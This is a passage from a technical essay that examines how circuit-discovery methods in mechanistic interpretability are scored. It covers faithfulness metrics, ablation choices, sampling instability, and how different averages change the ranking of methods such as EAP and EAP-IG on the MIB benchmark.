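The weights also explain the scores of random circuits. A method whose nine circuits all have a faithfulness of 0 gets a CMD of 0.749, because its faithfulness rises above 0 only on the straight line from the largest circuit to the full network. Random circuits have CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75, so they recover almost nothing. The method with zero faithfulness would have a CPR of 0.25, so 0 is the wrong floor for CPR.

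Since random circuits have nearly the same CMD in every cell, normalising CMD hardly changes the weights of the cells in an average. CPR is harder to handle because it has no upper limit, so methods can differ more in a cell where circuits can greatly outperform the full model. Two thirds or more of an average CPR gain can then come from one cell, as it did for Mondorf and colleagues with IOI in GPT-2.

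### Comparing edges, components and neurons

Methods also differ in what they return. Some rank edges, others rank whole components, and others pick out neurons, a word that Mueller and colleagues use for single dimensions of a component's output. To compare circuits of equal size they needed one unit, and they chose a weighted edge count:

|C| = the sum, over all edges (u, v) in C, of |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

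Here N_u is the set of neurons in component u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. Each edge is weighted by the fraction of neurons the circuit keeps in the component the edge comes from. Keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges. If a component has 768 neurons and ten outgoing edges, keeping all its neurons adds ten edges to the circuit's size, and keeping 192 adds 2.5.

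Under this rule, including a whole component adds a lot to a circuit's size, especially in early layers, where each component feeds many later ones. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor scores of component circuits to this added size. On IOI in GPT-2, the component version of attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CMD of 0.27, against 0.03 for the edge version. The gap suggests that the component version is a poor choice for finding small circuits, but it doesn't show that the method picked the wrong components.

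Gupta and colleagues had to convert fine units to coarse ones. An attention head computes queries and keys, which together determine the positions it reads from, and values, which determine what it copies. The methods they tested treat these three as separate nodes, but their training procedure fixed only which head does a job, not which of its parts. They therefore replace any query, key or value node with the whole head, in both the discovered circuit and the true one. This gives a method credit for a head when it finds only the query, but also penalizes it for a whole head when it wrongly includes a single key.

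There is less agreement on how to convert components to edges. Gupta and colleagues count an edge if a method keeps the components at both ends, whereas Mueller and colleagues count every edge that leaves a kept component. The toy network has an input, heads A and B, and an output. If a method keeps A but not B, the first convention counts three of the six edges (input → A, A → output and input → output). The second also counts input → B and A → B, which makes five.

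In real networks the difference can be much larger. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted ten InterpBench circuits to edge versions. It kept every outgoing edge of each circuit component, because copying just the listed edges could leave out contributions that the original circuit makes, and then checked that the converted circuit gave the same outputs as the original. The ten circuits grew by factors of 6 to 20, with one going from 30 edges to 587. Precision and circuit size are therefore comparable only between studies that count edges in the same way.

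### A shared measure for methods that look for variables

Some methods try to locate where a model stores a variable, such as the carry in an addition, and don't return a circuit. They may select individual neurons, the directions along which activations vary most, the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a few active entries from a large dictionary), or directions learned by DAS. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the language model and the causal model give the same answer. It puts all these methods on one scale because it depends only on what happens when the researcher swaps the selected part. To make the swap, Mueller and colleagues rewrite the language model's hidden vector in the method's coordinates, set the selected coordinates to their values on another input, and convert the vector back. They exclude examples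 the language model gets wrong without an intervention, so its ordinary mistakes don't lower the score.

The tasks share a scale but have different floors, where the floor is the score of an intervention that changes nothing. For the carry variable, half the input pairs always require a different answer. The other half are random, and about half of those require a different answer, so the floor is about 25%. For the questions about cities, half the prompts ask about the attribute under test and half about another attribute that should stay the same, so the floor is about 50%. On Llama-3.1, DAS averages 54% for the carry and 75% for a city's continent. Rescaling these scores so that the floor is 0 and 100% is 1 gives 0.39 and 0.50. The gap shrinks from 21 points to 0.11 on the new scale, so the variables look much closer in difficulty.

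IOI doesn't fit the scale. Its causal model predicts a logit difference instead of an answer, so Mueller and colleagues report squared error, where lower is better. For the identity of the repeated name, DAS has an error of 2.08, and swapping whole head outputs has an error of 2.82. If the whole-output swap is the floor and zero error is the ceiling, DAS scores 0.26. That score could be averaged with the others, but its floor is a fairly competent baseline, while theirs is an intervention that does nothing.

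High accuracy also doesn't establish what the model computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that two incompatible causal models can both score highly, and that a flexible enough mapping can reach a high score in a network that doesn't implement the hypothesis. A random network is a particularly useful floor here because it shows how much of the score the mapping can produce by itself.

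### How the choice of replacement changes the score

Faithfulness scores also depend on what the researcher puts in place of the activations outside the circuit, and normalising doesn't remove this dependence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found the scores highly sensitive to small changes in this choice. They argue that the choice is part of the task's definition. Replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next. With averages over similar prompts, that decision is already made, so the test covers only the choice of name. They also warn that overlap with a reference circuit can mislead if whoever found the reference used a different replacement.

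A correct circuit's score can change substantially depending on what replaces the rest of the network. Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the true circuit with either averages or zeros. The network that extracts unique tokens had an accuracy of 0.89 with averages but only 0.54 with zeros. The network that abbreviates tokens had an accuracy of 0.74 with averages and 0.89 with zeros.

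Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), citing Miller and colleagues, write that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Their CircuitKIT software, presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports six kinds of check instead of a single score.

The results of Mueller and colleagues contain a related reversal. They ran EAP with three kinds of replacement, including activations from the altered prompt and average activations, and evaluated all the circuits with the altered prompt. The altered-prompt version had a better CMD than the average-activation version in all 11 cells, for example 0.03 against 0.29 on IOI in GPT-2. On the network with known edges, where the score doesn't depend on a replacement, the average-activation version did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73, though this is a modest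 gap on one small network. Still, Mueller and colleagues expected the altered-prompt version to do better on CMD because its search more closely resembled the evaluation, so part of its lead may not reflect better circuits.

### Does the higher score go to the better circuit?

Geng and colleagues directly tested faithfulness as a measure. They used 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four in natural models whose circuits people had traced. For each task, they created up to 180 variants of the reference circuit by replacing between one part and three quarters of the circuit with the same number of parts from outside it. All the circuits for a task were therefore the same size, and the variants did not depend on any discovery method.

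They scored each circuit in two ways:

- Faithfulness was the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the full model's on 100 prompts. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- Behaviour was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that agreed with the full model's. For one task, which asks for a later year, they counted valid answers instead.

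They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better behaviour had the lower faithfulness. The behaviour score always used resampling, which replaces outside activations with those from other prompts. For faithfulness they tried three replacements. These are the shares of variant pairs misranked, by task:

| Replacement in the faithfulness score | Lowest task | Median task | Highest task |
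|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 0.7% | 3.0% | 16.3% |
| Average activations | 1.1% | 7.0% | 24.7% |
| Zeros | 8.4% | 24.5% | 70.2% |

With zero ablation, faithfulness misranked more than half the pairs on three tasks, which is worse than chance. On the task about years, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resample ablation to 53.4% with zero ablation, although the circuits and their behaviour scores stayed the same. But when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its variants, faithfulness misranked only 3.9% of the pairs with zero ablation, compared with 33.9% with mean ablation.

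The low rates under resampling should also be given somewhat less weight. The median loss from following the faithfulness score in a misranked pair was 1 percentage point in the natural models and about half a point in InterpBench. With 100 test prompts, 1 point can be a single prompt, so another sample might well reverse many of these pairs. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in the natural models, and 1,138 of the 4,787 in InterpBench, involved a loss of at least 5 points. When zeros were used instead of resampling, about two thirds of the misranked pairs involved a loss that large.

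Some disagreement is also expected because the two scores measure different things. A small shift in probabilities can change the top answer when two answers are close, and a large shift can leave it unchanged when they are not. Geng and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the analysis with two other faithfulness measures, based on differences in logits and in probabilities. Across all 14 tasks under resampling, the logit measure misranked 6.1% of pairs and the probability measure 5.2%, compared with 3.7% for KL divergence.

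A more serious reservation is that the behaviour score is also measured under resampling. It measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers in one artificial setting, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could do this without being the model's actual mechanism. The choice also favours resampling in the comparison between replacements, because a faithfulness score that uses resampling should agree more often with a behaviour score that uses it too. This probably explains some of the excess under zeros. A behaviour score based on zeros might have made resampling look like the poor choice instead.

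There is some evidence that the behaviour score tracks the mechanism. The ten InterpBench reference circuits agree with the full model on 97% to 100% of answers. For IOI, agreement falls from 99% for the published circuit to 48% when three quarters of its edges are swapped out. The published circuit for completing Python documentation is a weaker reference point. It agrees with its model on only 34% of answers, and three of the four discovery methods that Geng and colleagues ran found circuits of the same size that did better on average. If that circuit's score were used as the ceiling, those three methods would have normalised scores above 1 on average.

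Misranking was more common among circuits that discovery methods had produced. On the four tasks in natural models, with resampling, it affected 13.2% of pairs for edge SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. EAP-IG's high rate doesn't mean it finds the worst circuits, because each pair consists of two circuits from the same method, and a method whose circuits are all about equally good will produce many near ties. The average loss for EAP-IG was only 1.1 points.

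Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced activations cause the errors. The parts inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and one circuit may happen to perform better than another on these unusual inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in behaviour by at least half a point. They then restored the original activations on some of the outside connections, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

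This is good evidence that the replaced activations contribute to the errors, though with 50 attempts, some of the successes may be due to chance. With 5% of the groups restored, 72 pairs had a selection that worked on the prompts used for the search, but 12 of those failed on the other prompts. Knowing how often the same search overturns a correct ranking would also help. Restoration isn't a better way to score circuits, because the restored activations may give a circuit information that it couldn't have computed by itself.

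These errors matter more for a benchmark average if they favour particular methods. Geng and colleagues compared circuits from the same method, so their results don't show that existing rankings of methods are wrong. If misranking affects all methods about equally, averaging over many circuits and tasks will reduce its effect. But if a replacement favours one method's circuits, as the altered prompt may favour those from the version of EAP that searches with it, the same bias will appear in every task, and adding tasks will not remove it.

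## How uncertain is the score on a single task?

Repeating a test with new prompts from the same task usually gives a somewhat different circuit and score. Changing one of the method's settings can change both much more. An average over tasks is therefore an average of estimates, some less certain than others.

### Edge effects vary from prompt to prompt

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the search for a circuit as an estimation problem. A single intervention can measure an edge's effect for one prompt. But a circuit has to cover a whole task, so methods average each edge's effect over a sample of prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages.

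They computed the exact effects in GPT-2 small on IOI and on Greater-Than, where the model has to continue a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation above the mean.

If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean (0.5 / √100). If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%, and reducing it to 5% takes 400 prompts. Errors of this size hardly matter for an edge with a very large effect, but they determine whether an edge near the cut-off enters the circuit. EAP also tends to underestimate the exact effects, and more prompts won't correct that. The weak correlation with exact effects that Syed and colleagues found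 on one task suggests that EAP shrinks some effects more than others, whereas shrinking them all equally would be harmless.

### How far the circuit and its score move

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how this noise affects whole circuits. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset, and ran EAP-IG on each. They then compared every pair of resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges have an index of 14/26, or about 0.54.

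They did this for three tasks and three models, though one of the nine combinations is missing from the results. The third task, subject-verb agreement (SVA), is to choose the singular or plural verb that matches the subject. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Circuit error: mean | Circuit error: standard deviation | Mean Jaccard index |
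|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

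Resampling changes the score much less than it changes the circuit. The circuit error moves by a few hundredths, but the Jaccard index between circuits averages only 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. At the lowest value in the table, 0.33, they share about half.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean index above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only SVA in GPT-2 small meets this threshold, and it does so because EAP-IG finds the same single-edge circuit every time. Without that case, the average falls to 0.50. The index also treats all edges alike, so it can't distinguish a circuit with a stable core and changing peripheral edges from one that changes throughout.

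A high index also does not mean that a circuit is good, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary edges would have an index of 1. The SVA circuits in the two Llama models are among the most stable in the table, yet they disagree with the full model on at least three quarters of the prompts.

Missing cells distort an average here too. Méloux and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The published mean circuit error is 0.30 for the new datasets and 0.15 for the paraphrases, but they didn't paraphrase the SVA prompts, on which the Llama circuits do worst. Over the five cells that both experiments cover, the means are 0.16 for the new datasets and 0.15 for the paraphrases.

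Over the same five cells, the mean Jaccard index is 0.43 for resampled datasets and 0.75 for newly generated ones. This gap is harder to explain, because in theory two resamples of a dataset should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error is also much higher with resampled datasets (0.66) than with new ones (0.15). The two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets, so 0.561 may be too pessimistic for a benchmark that can generate many fresh prompts.

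### A steadier way to score edges

Some of this instability comes from the scoring rule. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP (conductance-based EAP). EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average slope between the two inputs. CEAP instead multiplies the slope at each step between the inputs by the change in activation over that step, and adds the products.

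Suppose, in an example adapted from their proof, that one edge's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. The edge contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the output, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average slope, which gives 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11. A second edge changes by 1 at every step with a slope of 1/3, so it contributes 1 and both methods give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher, although the second contributes more.

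For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. Across four models, the same three tasks and many circuit sizes, CEAP's Jaccard index was higher than or about equal to EAP-IG's. Each comparison is rough because four samples give only six pairs, and the pairs aren't independent. CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness, so a benchmark that averages faithfulness scores might not reflect that its circuits vary less between samples.

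### Different templates, different circuits

Adding prompts makes a score more precise only for the kind of prompt in the sample. Most of these datasets come from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names or nouns. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts per task, spread over different templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For SVA in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

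Applying a circuit to the wrong template can reverse the model's preference. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 small gives the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the other form. With the circuit found on that prompt, the correct form still leads by 0.07. With a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and", it trails by 0.22. Wu and colleagues picked out this single pair, so we can't tell from it how often such reversals happen.

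These results seem to clash with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. The results probably differ because Méloux and colleagues found each circuit from a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Averages over similar mixtures of templates can agree even when the circuits for individual templates differ.

A task's score therefore depends on the mix of templates in its dataset. Suppose a circuit scores 0.9 on one group of templates and 0.5 on another. A dataset with equal numbers of both gives 0.70, and one with three times as many prompts from the first group gives 0.80. Adding more prompts in either proportion would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove this difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the published IOI circuit scored consistently higher when the prompt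 named the giver first than when it named the recipient first.

### Two ways to average a ratio

Faithfulness has a further problem because it is a ratio, the circuit's behaviour divided by the full model's. One can compute the ratio for each prompt and average the results, or average the circuit's and the model's behaviour separately and then divide. In this made-up example, behaviour is the logit difference:

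| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The mean of the ratios is (0.9 + 0.9 + 5.0) / 3 = 2.27. The ratio of the means is (3.6 + 1.8 + 0.5) / (4.0 + 2.0 + 0.1) = 5.9 / 6.1 = 0.97. The circuit is off by 0.4 on both the first and the third prompt, but on the third the model's difference between the two answers is only 0.1, so the same error produces a ratio of 5. Dropping that prompt would lower the mean of the ratios by 1.37, to 0.9, but the ratio of the means by only 0.07.

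Miller and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the IOI circuit's score depends on whether it is calculated as a ratio of means or a mean of ratios. The circuit's discoverers got 87% using the ratio of means, and the mean of ratios was substantially higher. On a few prompts, the circuit's faithfulness was in the tens of thousands of percent.

Wu and colleagues found similar extremes on SVA. Unfaithfulness, the distance between faithfulness and 1, reached about 20 on one prompt, even though they had found a circuit specifically for that prompt. The circuit's unfaithfulness was 0.27 with only 31 edges but rose to around 80 at a larger size. They traced such extremes to the denominator. Unfaithfulness tended to be highest on prompts where the full model showed little behaviour, even though the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there.

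Dividing by a small number doesn't quite explain everything, because the most important edges also lose far more of their contribution than minor ones on prompts where the behaviour is weak. A circuit of fixed size then captures a smaller share of the total, so it does reproduce less of the model's behaviour in relative terms.

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of the means, partly because prompts with weak behaviour have little effect on it. They also argue that it matches the methods, which average edge effects over prompts before choosing a circuit. Both reasons are good, but errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure. In the example, the circuit falls short by a total of 0.6 on the first two prompts and overshoots by 0.4 on the third, so the net error is 0.2 / 6.1, or 0.03. Adding the absolute errors instead gives 1.0 / 6.1, or 0.16. This version also works when some denominators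 are small, and it describes more fairly how well the circuit matches the model.

### What more prompts cannot fix

Using more prompts reduces sampling noise but not the effect of a setting. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying how they estimated edge effects, how they combined those effects across prompts, and what they substituted for the activations.

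On Greater-Than, six of the seven combinations had a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20, although their circuits ranged from 10 to 28 edges. The 10-edge and 28-edge circuits share three edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.086. The seventh combination, which replaced activations with a separate average for each token position, had a circuit error of 0.41. This is about 0.2 higher than the others, compared with a standard deviation of 0.02 from resampling the prompts.

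If the noise and the effect of the settings are independent, their variances add up:

total standard deviation = √(s² / n + t²)

Here s is the standard deviation between prompts, n is the number of prompts, and t is the standard deviation between reasonable settings. With s = 0.30 and t = 0.05, 100 prompts give a total uncertainty of 0.058 and 10,000 prompts give 0.050, so the extra 9,900 prompts reduce it very little. Only repeating the analysis under other settings would show that t is 0.05 and not zero.

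Related research shows how large t can be. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied automated explanations of sparse autoencoder features. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what the feature responds to. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activations, and the score is how well it predicts them. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. For reference, they also varied the autoencoder's architecture, which is what researchers usually want to compare.

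Scoring on the small model Pythia-160M was repeated with five random draws of examples. The mean "simulation" score over the features, a correlation between predicted and actual activations, was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. Each mean covers roughly 240 features, so the usual formula gives it a standard error of about 0.02. The standard deviation between the five means is 0.24, more than ten times as large, so the usual standard error from a single draw would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

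If chance had affected each feature separately, its effects would mostly have averaged out over so many features, so something that all the features in a run had in common probably changed too. Differences between explanations did not cause the variation in scores for at least one feature, which van der Ben and colleagues examined closely. Its five explanations were nearly identical, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

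The results depended heavily on the type of score. For "detection", where the second model only has to tell activating texts from others, the five means all lay between 0.61 and 0.63. But even here, the scores of individual features were unstable. Only about 18% of their variance came from lasting differences between features, so another draw would have ranked the features quite differently.

van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributed to the total variance. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for about half or somewhat more (the main text and the appendix give different figures), and architecture for only a few percent. These shares are approximate because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices. Some of the variance between text collections may also be real, since a feature can behave differently in computer code and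 in encyclopedia articles.

The features in this study have no known causal structure, so there is no right answer to compare the explanations with. The study measures whether scores are repeatable, and a repeatable score could still be wrong. Its figures don't transfer to benchmarks with known circuits, where the scoring usually involves no language model. They are still a reason to repeat a few complete runs on such benchmarks before trusting a standard error computed from a single run.

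### Which variation is harmful?

Researchers disagree about how worrying the variation in scores between prompts is. Miller and colleagues regard it as a defect of the circuit. They argue that a good circuit should be about equally faithful on every prompt, and that a good average may just be the result of very high scores offsetting very low ones. Wu and colleagues call the variation largely benign, because the extreme scores come from the denominator.

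Both can be right about different prompts. Small denominators explain the scores in the thousands of percent, but they don't explain the errors of a circuit whose logit differences are 4, 2 and 0 on three prompts where the full model's is always 2. That circuit's average faithfulness is a perfect 1 by either method of averaging, even though it is badly wrong on two of the three prompts. Publishing the raw gaps along with the ratios would let readers tell the two situations apart.

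Wu and colleagues argue that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable, because models use different circuits for different templates and the number of possible templates is unlimited. They looked for a solution in models that other researchers had trained to have few nonzero weights, but these models did the same. The argument seems strong for tasks in natural language models, though the evidence comes from a handful of simple tasks and small models. The problem should matter less for networks like those of Gupta and colleagues, which are trained in a way that pushes them to use one circuit for every input.

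Méloux and colleagues think the instability is large enough to undermine current reporting practices, whatever its cause. They say one possible cause is noise, which more data or better estimates could reduce. The other is non-identifiability, meaning that several circuits fit the evidence equally well and no amount of data can single one out. They can't determine from their experiments how much each contributes.

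How much this matters for a benchmark depends on what the benchmark scores. Six of the Greater-Than runs had nearly equal circuit errors, but their scores for overlap with a reference circuit would have differed greatly.

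## When does the choice of average change the ranking?

For the summaries discussed here, the choice of average can change the order of two methods only if each beats the other in at least one cell of the results table. In *MIB*'s circuit results, the leading methods are so close that any of three can come first, depending on how the same published numbers are averaged.

### Three methods and eleven cells

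The three methods are EAP-IG-inputs, EAP-IG-activations and plain EAP with activations from the altered prompt. Mueller and colleagues report a CMD for each in all 11 cells. CMD is the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's, so lower is better.

| Task | Model | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
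| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Science, easy | Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science, easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Science, hard | Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

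These cells give the following summaries:

| Summary | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP | EAP-IG-activations | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 11 cells | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.095 | inputs |
| Mean of five task means | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.129 | inputs and EAP level |
| Mean of four model means | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.067 | inputs |
| Mean weighted by test prompts | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.078 | inputs |
| Median cell | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | inputs and activations level |
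| Mean of the middle seven cells | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.051 | activations |
| Mean rank among the three | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.86 | activations |
| Worst cell | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.37 | EAP |

Mueller and colleagues state that EAP-IG-inputs is best on average, which is correct for the plain mean. The "Average" column of their online leaderboard uses the same mean. They call it a macro-average, but it gives equal weight to each cell, not to each task.

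EAP-IG-activations has a poor mean because of two cells, the easy and hard science questions on Llama-3.1, which contribute 0.67 of its total of 1.04. Over the other nine cells, it has the best mean of the three methods, 0.041 compared with 0.047 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.060 for EAP.

Each summary rewards something different:

| Summary | Formula for scores x₁, …, xₙ | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
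| Mean over cells | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | large gains, especially on tasks with many cells |
| Macro-average | mean of the task means | large gains on any task |
| Micro-average | Σ kₜxₜ / Σ kₜ, where task t has kₜ items | gains on tasks with many items |
| Median | the middle value in sorted order | a good score in just over half the cells |
| Trimmed mean | mean after dropping g values at each end | good typical scores |
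| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | percentage improvements, even where the scores are tiny |
| Mean rank | mean of the method's rank in each cell | beating other methods often, by any margin |
| Win rate | (m − mean rank) / (m − 1), for m methods | the same as mean rank |
| Worst case | the least good value | having no bad failures |

### How weights decide a close race

EAP-IG-inputs loses its lead over EAP when the average is taken over task means instead of cell means. Within tasks, it is ahead of EAP by 0.038 on IOI and 0.010 on arithmetic, behind by 0.013 on multiple choice and 0.040 on the hard science questions, and level on the easy ones. For any choice of task weights, the overall difference between the two methods is the weighted mean of these five differences.

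If every cell has equal weight, IOI counts four times and the hard science questions count once, so EAP-IG-inputs leads by 0.007. If every task has equal weight, the two large differences nearly cancel and EAP leads by 0.001, which is a tie because the published scores have only two decimals.

The tie also depends on what counts as a task. Mueller and colleagues separate easy and hard science questions because the models' accuracy on them differs so much. If all three science cells form one task, the task means average 0.060 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.066 for EAP and 0.085 for EAP-IG-activations, so EAP-IG-inputs leads again. The scores don't determine which division is right. Equal weights for tasks suit a claim about behaviours in general, while someone who mainly studies Llama-sized models has good reason to give the cells for those models more weight.

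On *MIB*'s private test set, EAP-IG-inputs leads under both averages. The cell means, in the same order of methods, are 0.068, 0.092 and 0.094, and the averages of the five task means are 0.084, 0.098 and 0.130. The cell scores for EAP-IG-inputs hardly change between the two test sets, but EAP's score on easy science questions in Llama-3.1 goes from 0.11 to 0.20. So the tie on the public set is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

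### Medians and trimmed means

Ranking by median can put a method below one that it outscores in most cells. On CPR, the companion measure on which higher is better, EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP-IG-activations in nine of the 11 cells, ties in one and loses in one. Its mean is also higher, 1.56 to 1.30, but its median is lower, 1.53 to 1.57. With 11 cells, each method's median is its score in a single cell, and for EAP-IG-inputs that happens to be the only cell where it loses.

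People usually prefer a median because a few extreme scores can dominate a mean. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied this problem in programs that learn to play video games. They scaled the scores for each game so that 0 matches a random player and 1 an average human. Two of the programs they compared on 55 Atari games scored above 50 on *James Bond*. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to the mean over 55 games, almost as much as playing all of them at human level.

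Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean to the median, because a program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The interquartile mean pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. It resists outliers and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. The ranking of the programs on the Atari games still changed with the summary used, for example between the median and the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues call the choice of the best summary an open question.

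A quarter of the 11 cells is 2.75, which rounds down to two cells dropped at each end. This puts EAP-IG-activations first in the CMD comparison, 0.051 against 0.054, because the dropped cells include its two failures on science questions. The procedure also drops different cells for different methods, so the three trimmed means cover different sets of tasks. At the upper end, it drops the hard science questions for all three methods. The other cell dropped there is multiple choice in Llama-3.1 for EAP-IG-inputs, IOI in Qwen-2.5 for EAP, and the easy science questions in Llama-3.1 for EAP-IG-activations.

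Trimming seems a poor choice for CMD, which has no outliers like those on *James Bond*, since even random circuits score only about 0.7. The two failures also recur on the private set, where the same cells score 0.30 and 0.38, so they are not accidents of the test prompts. Anyone planning to use the method on a larger model and a harder task would want to know about these failures.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest another summary, the optimality gap, for cases where gains beyond some target don't matter. It averages only the shortfall from the target. If a CMD of 0.05 counts as good enough, the average excess over it is 0.033 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.035 for EAP and 0.061 for EAP-IG-activations. The optimality gap ignores differences between 0.01 and 0.03, which few users would notice, but someone has to choose the target.

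Scoring each method by its worst result goes furthest in this direction. All three methods do worst on the hard science questions, so the ranking depends on only one task in one model, where EAP leads by 0.04. A worst-case score is useful for ruling out methods that sometimes fail badly, but it is a fragile basis for a ranking.

### Ratios and the geometric mean

Researchers often report a score as a multiple of some baseline's score. Taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios can make the winner depend on which baseline is used. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the arithmetic mean of normalised benchmark results leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead.

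The choice of average can change the ranking even with only two computers and two programs. Suppose computer A takes 10 seconds on the first program and 100 on the second, while computer B takes 20 and 50.

| Baseline | A's ratios | A's mean | B's ratios | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

With the arithmetic mean, each computer looks 25% slower than the other when the other is the baseline. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so the computers tie whichever one is the baseline.

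The same thing happens with *MIB*'s scores. If we leave out arithmetic, where two of the scores are 0.00, EAP-IG-inputs has on average 1.08 times the CMD of EAP-IG-activations, but EAP-IG-activations has 1.14 times the CMD of EAP-IG-inputs. An author could therefore make either method look worse by choosing the other as the baseline. The geometric means of the ratios are 0.985 and 1.015, so with that average EAP-IG-inputs is very slightly better whichever method is the baseline.

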